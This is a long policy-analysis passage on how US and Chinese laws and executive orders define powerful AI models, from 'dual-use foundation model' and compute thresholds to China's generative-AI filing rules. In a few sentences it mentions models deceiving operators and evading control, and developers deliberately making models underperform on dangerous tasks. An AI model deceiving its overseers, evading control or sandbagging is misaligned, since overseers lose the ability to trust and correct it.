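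Critics thought Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act too far, and the courts never settled whether he had. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that the act was traditionally for boosting production, stockpiling and acquiring tangible goods, and that demands for information about AI models had little connection with those aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the act expressly authorises the government to collect information for studies of what American industry can do for national defence. That argument works well for a survey but is less convincing for permanent quarterly reports about a model's dangers, though the bureau did explain why the defence industry might need to know about them.

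### Open models and the language of weapons

Section 4.6 of the order required the Commerce Department to consult the public about dual-use foundation models with "widely available" weights, meaning weights that anyone can download. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 comments and published its report in July 2024.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or see what people do with them. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can fine-tune an open model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy. But open weights also reduce the market power of the biggest developers, let smaller organisations study and improve models, and allow a hospital to process patients' records without sending them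 to an AI company.

NTIA decided to consider only "marginal" risks and benefits, which had to meet three conditions. The risk or benefit must differ between open and closed models. It must be greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. And future releases must add to the risk or benefit of models already available, because restrictions can't recall weights that people have downloaded. If an open model gave the same instructions for making a poison as an ordinary search, those instructions would be no reason to restrict the model's weights.

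On this basis, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and remain ready to limit access. The agency admitted that, under this plan, proof of a serious danger might arrive only after a developer had released the model.

The term "dual-use foundation model" was awkward for people who publish open models because it applied the vocabulary of arms control to software that students and small firms download every day. One reply is that "dual-use" implies a legitimate use, and export officials list items designed only for war separately. Another is that the definition covers only models that pose a serious risk, so most open models fall outside it. Section 4.6 also called for input on both the benefits and the dangers of openness.

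These replies are convincing about the text of the order but less so about how officials used the term. NTIA wrote that it would use "foundation model" as a synonym for "dual-use foundation model", though it acknowledged that some foundation models have no dual-use capabilities. It called Mixtral a dual-use foundation model without showing that Mixtral posed a serious risk. Once officials apply the label to any large open model, the danger condition no longer limits what the label covers, and the complaint about treating such models as weapons becomes reasonable.

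Still, the label didn't lead to hostile recommendations. The Open Technology Institute, in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), welcomed NTIA's account of the benefits of open models. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, noted that people commonly called these models "open foundation models", the short form NTIA also adopted.

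In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for guidance on testing these models, the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked for a definition that used "or" instead of "and", so that it would cover more models. It also wanted specific security standards for open models, because their safeguards are easy to remove.

### How easy is "easily"?

The order uses the phrase "could be easily modified" without specifying how much money, time or skill an easy modification may take.

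Compute doesn't provide an obvious limit either. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on another 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^19, 150,000 times less. By that measure almost any fine-tuning is easy, and almost any large model might qualify if somebody had the right data. But the data may be the difficult part, because a person who wants to teach a model to design pathogens needs reliable material on pathogens and enough knowledge to tell whether the model's answers are correct.

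The drafters still had a good reason to include the phrase "could be easily modified". Without it, a developer could train a model to perform badly on dangerous tasks, publish the weights, and argue that the model was harmless, even if users could quickly restore the missing abilities. Defenders of the order could also point out that companies didn't have to interpret "easily" to know whether to report, because reporting depended on compute thresholds. But that doesn't help anyone who uses the definition for another purpose, such as deciding which models need careful testing.

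NIST's guidance was the natural place to make the test more precise, but the draft gave no figure for how cheap or quick a modification had to be to count as "easy". The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within NIST, published the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and invited comments. Stanford HAI's *Response to U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Request for Comment* was one of the replies. The draft set out a voluntary process for managing risk. It advised developers to estimate a planned model's dangerous abilities before training, protect the weights from theft, test for misuse before release and watch for misuse afterwards.

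The definition also covers more than misuse. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack is misusing it, but a model might deceive its operators and evade their control without a user intending harm.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Section 3(k) and the instruction in section 4.2 to collect reports lost their legal force. The Commerce Department had proposed a reporting rule but hadn't finalised it before the revocation. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as still a proposal in November 2024. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could use it for a similar purpose.

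Three days later Trump signed a second order, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation therefore didn't automatically cancel the documents that used the term "dual-use foundation model". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the second order more broadly, as directing officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

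NTIA's report and NIST's July 2024 guidance on secure software development both used "dual-use foundation models" in their titles. The AI Safety Institute also used the term in the title of its misuse guidance, and published a second draft five days before Trump took office. None of these documents required companies to report under section 4.2.

Concern about the dangers listed in the definition also outlasted it. In May, Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the administration was considering evaluations of advanced models before release. Officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software, the second of the three examples of danger in Biden's definition. The AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had already completed more than 40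 evaluations. When Trump signed an order on the subject in June, his officials did not use Biden's term or definition. The new term was "covered frontier model", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

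## Frontier model as a legal definition in the United States

"Frontier model" was already a legal term in California when the Trump administration adopted "covered frontier model" in June 2026. "Frontier" is awkward in a statute because it refers to whichever models lead at the moment, while a company needs to know whether a law covers its own model. State legislators dealt with this by setting a threshold for the number of computing operations used to train a model. The Trump administration uses a secret test to decide which models are covered, and some members of Congress want a numerical threshold that officials could later raise.

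### Compute and company size

California's first attempt, SB 1047, used the term "covered model". The bill, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, defined this as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices. The compute threshold matched the reporting threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110. If another company fine-tuned a covered model, the result counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

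SB 1047's cost condition would have exempted larger training runs as computing got cheaper. If a training run slightly above 10^26 operations cost $110 million in one year and $55 million two years later, the bill would have covered the first model but not the second, even if the two were identical. This would have spared universities and small companies, but training a model for less money doesn't make it safer.

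Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because its definition covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, but its definition doesn't meet that objection. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. It drops the cost condition but still exempts small models. Because it covers only foundation models, it also excludes very large specialised systems, which SB 1047 could have covered. Newsom had a reason to accept this, because a badly placed boundary does less damage when the law requires less of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely,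 whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose information.

The California law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This is nearly the same wording that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 and EU negotiators later abandoned. The California law also retains the word "distinctive", which the EU corrected to "distinct".

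All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates has annual gross revenues above $500 million, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Two developers with identical models can therefore have different duties if their revenues differ. The revenue threshold protects small developers, as SB 1047's cost condition would have done, but it still covers a high-revenue company that finds a way to train models cheaply.

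New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from larger ones. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions "in favor of California's language", and Illinois has since matched the definition in its SB 315. Developers can now apply one test in three states, but New York gave up its distillation clause, the only one in these laws aimed at small models with the abilities of large ones.

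California counts the compute used for the original training run and for later modifications such as fine-tuning, so if a start-up downloads an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly, the result is still a frontier model. But the law's duties fall on frontier developers, and a company is one only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the frontier-model threshold. The start-up has no duties under the law, even if its fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards.

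### A classified threshold

The June 2026 order arose from Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over fears that the order would make American companies less competitive. The final version gave the government 30 days to examine a model, rather than the 90 days first proposed.

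Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order "does not define covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It instead gives officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model qualifies as one. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*,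 Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden take the director's role to include deciding which models qualify.

The order also creates a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. By its terms, the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

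The order uses the word "frontier", but its test is a model's hacking ability rather than its rank among other models. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category, whereas Biden's definition named both dangers. The section refers simply to "AI models" and sets no conditions about broad training data, range of tasks, compute or revenue, so a specialised hacking model could presumably qualify. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is almost the same wording as the British government's 2023 definition. That may be a fair guess about which models officials have in mind, but the order doesn't require a model to be general-purpose or to match the most advanced ones.

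### How the test has worked so far

The government restricted models before the classified benchmark was due. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". The Center for American Progress concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only", because any developer can see what happened to Anthropic.

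The Commerce Department didn't need to classify Anthropic's models as covered frontier models to use export controls, which are a separate legal power. The definition in the June order has therefore mattered less so far than the threat of other measures. The think tank opposes the administration on most subjects, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects instead to the lack of public rules.

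In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework but didn't publish it. Developers therefore can't look up the criteria for the category as they can a compute threshold. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* suggests that a company might underestimate its own model and unknowingly break its voluntary commitment by releasing it. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Levi and colleagues advise companies to start testing their models' cyber abilities themselves and to consider whether staff will need security clearances.

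The administration's partial answer is that developers can ask about a model before they finish it, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models". Keeping some of the test secret is also defensible, because published hacking problems would show attackers what the government considers difficult, and developers could train their models on them. But officials could publish the level of ability that matters without publishing the problems. And when officials answer one company privately, nobody else can check whether its competitor got the same treatment. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use this secrecy to favour some companies over others. Several senators have written to the administration for details.

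Another weakness, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that the framework will miss models it was meant to cover if a major developer declines to take part or if officials draw the criteria narrowly.

### A number that officials can raise

Members of Congress have mostly started from California's definition. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act used the same compute threshold but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, counted a developer as a "frontier developer" only if it also had gross revenue above $50 million. The states use revenue only to identify large developers.

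The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, grew out of that draft. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the bill on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill has the same three-part definition of a foundation model as SB 53, including the word "distinctive", and the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but a different test of company size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large frontier developer must have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below.

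The two size tests can give opposite results. A start-up might have earned $300 million in three years, $200 million of it in the last, and spent $2 billion on AI. It would be below California's revenue threshold but would be a large developer under the federal bill. A bank with revenues of $20 billion a year that spends $400 million on a single frontier model is a large developer in California but not under the bill. The federal test seems better for finding companies that are serious about building the most advanced models, because spending is more direct evidence of that than revenue. However, a well-funded laboratory that spent billions before selling much would stay out of the bill's large tier until its revenues passed $50 million.

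The bill deals with danger separately from its definition of a frontier model, through the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company can therefore determine whether its model is a frontier model by counting operations, and assess the danger afterwards.

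The text also specifies what to compare a model with, which Biden's definition left open. Help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", and the risk from a model's output doesn't count if people can find substantially similar information elsewhere.

A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official should set them to cover only the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk," taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. But the bill only lets the official raise the thresholds. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a quarter of the compute, 10^26 would be too high, but the official could not lower it. The drafters evidently worried more about covering too many companies than too few. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor,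 praised the bill's focus on "the handful of companies" at the top, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover any "advanced artificial intelligence system" trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. This process could lower or raise the threshold, though probably not quickly.

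| Law, bill or order | Term | What a model must meet | Who can change the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Covered model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | A state agency, for the compute figure, from 2027 |
| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | Foundation model, more than 10^26 operations | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Advanced artificial intelligence system | More than 10^26 operations | Congress, on the energy secretary's proposal |
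| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Covered frontier model | A classified level of cyber capability | The director of the NSA |
| H.R. 9925 (2026) | Frontier model | Foundation model, more than 10^26 operations | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

Two stronger proposals followed in the autumn. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and the sponsors have since released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan has meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a sponsor.

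The definition matters more in these newer bills because of what they would require for a model that meets it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision contains no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. SAFE could therefore cover a model that is never offered to customers, which the EU's duties may not. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also require limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", so the government could act on a model before it was finished.

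Schiff's office describes the target of MONITOR as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The phrase combines being the most advanced with being the most dangerous, and a legal definition has to separate the two. A company would have far more reason to dispute which of them the government must prove if it had to wait for approval than if it only had to publish a report.

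### An objection to fixed thresholds

Michelle Lopes Maldonado argued in August 2026 that there is "no strong technical basis" for these definitions. She was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. No model on the market had used 10^26 operations when Biden chose that threshold, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, a threshold that legislators meant for a handful of models would apply to many unremarkable ones.

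Maldonado also expects the threshold to miss strong models as training becomes more efficient and distillation spreads. Newer models do much of their computing when they answer a question, after training has ended. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to consult industry, write a definition based on relevant capabilities and update it regularly. She thinks the EU comes closer to this because the AI Act refers to the most advanced models and lets the Commission amend the threshold.

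The projection is a less serious problem than it looks, because it counts models rather than companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so many of the 200 models could come from the same few firms or from firms with lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act would also let an official raise the threshold if too many models crossed it. The bill does not provide for dangerous models that stay below the threshold, so Maldonado's criticism stands on that point.

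Maldonado's capability test would come too late for rules about how to train a model or protect it during training, a problem that Anderljung and colleagues identified in 2023. The June order already uses roughly the kind of definition she proposes, since officials assess a relevant capability and can revise the threshold as models improve. The main complaint about the order's definition is that developers can't tell in advance what qualifies. Publishing the criteria would remove much of that complaint, but legislators would still need something like a compute threshold for duties that apply before a model can be tested, even if a capability test later exempted the models that turned out to be harmless.

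### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other official documents. A week earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the speech he held a poll on his social network, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

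The executive order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" without changing which technology is covered. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the new term includes whatever meets the definition of artificial intelligence in an existing federal statute. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An email spam filter easily meets it, so a federal agency should now describe its spam filter as Super Intelligence. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a still hypothetical AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything, so readers of federal documents will have to work out which meaning the author intended.

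The order doesn't change definitions in statutes, because a president can't amend an act of Congress by executive order. Existing regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording unless they are amended separately. State laws such as SB 53 don't depend on federal vocabulary. Wiley warns that the terms in federal documents may now diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes.

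Trump did start a process that could change the statute. He gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the existing definition of AI. It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline, because he could submit the proposal within the government without publishing it. Congress would have to pass any new definition. The result could affect the rules for frontier models, since H.R. 9925 takes its meaning of "artificial intelligence" from the same statute. If Congress narrowed that definition to systems superior to people, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the bill.

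Newsweek reported on 6 December that usage remained mixed. Soon after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had announced that it was updating its communications to include the new term. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House now has an "SI Force", which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The order doesn't bind members of Congress, who still write "artificial intelligence" in their bills.

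## Generative AI and large models: the terms of Chinese regulation

Chinese regulators have largely avoided the American problem of defining the most powerful models, because their main binding rules apply to services that generate content for the public, regardless of how capable the underlying model is. The provider of a basic public image generator can therefore have legal duties that a laboratory using a far more capable model internally does not. Most of these rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), the internet regulator, which already controlled what people in China could read and post online.

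### Recommendations and synthetic media

The CAC began by regulating algorithms that choose what people see, such as those behind news feeds and search results. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation of rules that took effect in March 2022, lists five types of algorithm, including a "generative or synthetic" type. The drafters treated generating content as another way of putting information in front of users, alongside ranking and filtering it. Regulators were to grade providers by a list of factors that included their influence on public opinion, their number of users and the importance of their data, but not the ability of the underlying model.

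Under these rules, a provider must file its algorithm with the regulator if its AI service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Both terms come from a 2018 regulation on forums, chat groups, live-streaming and other services that let people express themselves publicly or could move them to act together.

Rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, followed in January 2023. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) define it as technology that uses generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The drafters were mostly worried about deepfakes, so providers had to label face swaps and imitated voices. But the drafters' examples also included question-and-answer dialogue, so the definition covered chatbots. "Technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology to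 providers, had to file too, so the rules also applied to some upstream developers.

The CAC nevertheless published a draft regulation specifically on generative AI three months later, on 11 April 2023. Hogan Lovells' *China's proposals to regulate generative AI* attributes the timing to the sudden popularity of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen.

### The Interim Measures

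The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures define generative AI technology as "models and relevant technologies" that can generate content such as text, images, audio or video. They apply to anyone who uses this technology to provide such content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They set no minimum for the model's size, range of tasks or training compute. At about the same time, the European Parliament was adding duties for generative AI to its draft law, but it treated generative AI only as a special case of foundation models.

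The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can build a model for its own lawyers without any duties under the Measures, and so could a laboratory that built the country's strongest model for internal use. It's less clear whether the Measures apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no service itself. The developer has made the technology public, but whoever installs the model and offers it to users is more obviously the service provider.

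The table compares the final text with the April draft, which DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces in both languages.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generates content from "algorithms, models, or rules" | Models and related technologies that can generate content |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public gets no service |
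| Accuracy | Content must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take steps to improve accuracy |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Illegal output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Correct promptly, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

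The draft's definition of generative AI might have covered even a program that fills names into a standard letter, because such a program produces text from rules. The accuracy requirement was a bigger problem. Language models produce likely text, which is sometimes false, so no provider could have guaranteed that everything its chatbot wrote was true.

Whether the draft covers research depends partly on how it is translated. In DigiChina's English, the draft applies to research and development as well as to services for the public. The Chinese sentence can also mean that it applies only to people who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. The exemption in the final text resolved this ambiguity.

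The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) thought the final version was more tolerant of immature services than the draft and put more emphasis on innovation. The CAC had released the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the Measures, including the planning agency and the ministries for science and industry. These bodies' interest in the growth of Chinese AI may explain some of the changes, but so may the public comments the CAC received on the draft.

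### Filing a service

Before offering a chatbot in China, a company has to determine whether the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. If it could, the Measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing. A company has a good argument that a tool that only translates machine manuals doesn't qualify, but that argument is harder to make for a general chatbot, because users can discuss politics with it.

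The next step depends on whose model the company uses. If its product directly calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company registers the product with the local branch of the internet regulator. If it has trained its own model, it needs a national filing for the service, submitted through the same local branch. A company that fine-tunes a filed model presumably needs a national filing too, because it is doing more than calling the model.

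For the algorithm filing, the company reports its name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm and the results of its own assessment, among other things. The 2022 rules give it ten working days after launch to file, and regulators then have 30 working days to issue a filing number if the documents are complete. The separate filing for generative services works more like a licence. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, only after regulators had cleared it. Once a product is online, the company must also display the filed model's name and number.

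By 31 October 2026, the CAC had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the regulator's 20 November notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed a national filing, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

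These are counts of services, not models. For example, a headline on *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), a page from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that Apple completed a filing in November to add tablets and laptops to its Apple Intelligence service. Under a rule about models, putting the same model on another device would not normally require a new filing.

The registry also covers only part of the market. In July 2026 the law firm Merits & Tree reported that the CAC had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses. That is several times the number of services and applications on the official lists.

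### From forbidden content to a pass rate

Article 4 of the Measures bans content such as incitement to subversion or separatism, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, obscenity, and information that is both false and harmful. Providers must also take steps against discrimination. Nobody can check every answer a chatbot might give, so Chinese standards bodies turned these rules into tests on samples.

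AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, of February 2024, set out the first version of the safety requirements. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as the yardstick for the security assessment in the Measures. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in the content a model produces, including those in Article 4, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers.

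The provider needs a bank of test questions that could draw such content out of the model. According to Tech Jack Solutions, which publishes guidance on AI compliance, the bank must have at least 2,000 questions, and the provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. All the risks count equally toward this rate, from inciting separatism to insulting old people.

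The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or clearly designed to get illegal content, and must answer all others, so a provider can't pass by blocking every sensitive question. The 2024 document required a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions in a bank it should refuse and no more than 5% of those in a bank it should answer.

Providers must also test their training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, they must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", they can't use the source. They must repeat the check after collecting the data, and then filter whatever they keep.

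Although the Measures regulate services, these tests assess the model itself. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing, so a filter that deletes bad answers before they reach the user doesn't improve the pass rate. The tests measure how often a model produces forbidden content, which is a very poor measure of how capable it is. A weak model that often repeats ethnic slurs would fail, while a model with exceptional hacking skills could pass if its sampled answers contained no forbidden content.

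The standard is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support filing and registration, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. CSET, which translated the text, finds it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese developers compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

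### "Large model"

In everyday Chinese, people in the industry usually say "large model" (大模型, *da moxing*), which covers much the same models as "foundation model". When the Internet Society of China, an industry association, published compliance guidelines for "general large models" in 2025, it put "general-purpose foundational model" in the English title.

Officials tend to say "large models" when promoting the technology and "generative AI services" when regulating it. On a single page, *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025), a report from China's internet network information centre, cites the government's 2025 promise to support the wide use of large models and lists the Interim Measures for generative AI services among the policies that keep AI development orderly. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) offers vouchers towards computing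 power, API fees and training text to companies that work on large models and agents.

City governments also use the term for services filed with the CAC. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) claims more than 200 "registered large models", or 30% of the national total. That fits the CAC's figure of 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so the city was evidently counting services rather than models.

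None of these documents sets a minimum size for a "large model". Merits & Tree reports that Samsung phones will carry MiniCPM, a "large model" small enough to run on a phone. Listing guidelines from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) make it easier for large-model companies with little revenue to sell shares. Applicants must show that they lead their field technically, and the exchange considers model size alongside robustness, safety and recent rankings in major evaluations. A national testing standard, 国家市场监督管理总局's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), measures a model's ability to understand separately from its ability to generate.

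A legal threshold for "large model" would have served little purpose, because providers' main duties depend on the service, and officials who hand out subsidies or approve listings can judge each application. Chinese companies also have an incentive to claim the label, since they may get money for having a "large model", whereas companies in California have an incentive to avoid the "frontier model" label because it brings duties.

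The choice of terms also reflects the institutions that use them. A stock exchange or an industry office wants to identify companies worth supporting, and a large model suggests ambition. The CAC's main concern is what reaches the public, and it has kept the public-opinion test in all three sets of rules. The Measures also deal with personal data, copyright and discrimination, but a model of modest capability can cause harm in these areas, so a capability threshold would not have suited them either.

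### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to give the term "large model" a legal role of its own in export controls. They published a draft revision of their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft would add 40 entries, 23 of them on AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

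The ban on large models depends on their training data. A small model trained on sensitive state data might be banned if officials regard it as "large", while a much stronger one trained on public text would not be. The American rule of January 2025 relied on training compute instead.

Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a model containing restricted technology on servers in Brazil. If Brazilian customers used the same model through an API, the controls would not apply, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a line between transferring technology and providing access. Technology that developers have already made public, for instance as open-source software, would also be exempt. Within China, the CAC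 regulates API access as a service, while the commerce ministry is more concerned with whether foreigners could obtain the technology itself.

The catalogue is still a draft, but companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it appeared. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). AsiaOne presents it as part of China's rivalry with the United States.

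### Chinese uses of "frontier"

Chinese documents about severe risks have moved closer to the terms used abroad. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee released in September 2024, warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that it might one day escape human control. A second version in September 2025 gave loss of control more prominence and proposed grading risks by a system's capability, which it called level of intelligence, and by the setting and scale of its use. The framework isn't binding, and it covers AI in general without a separate class for frontier models.

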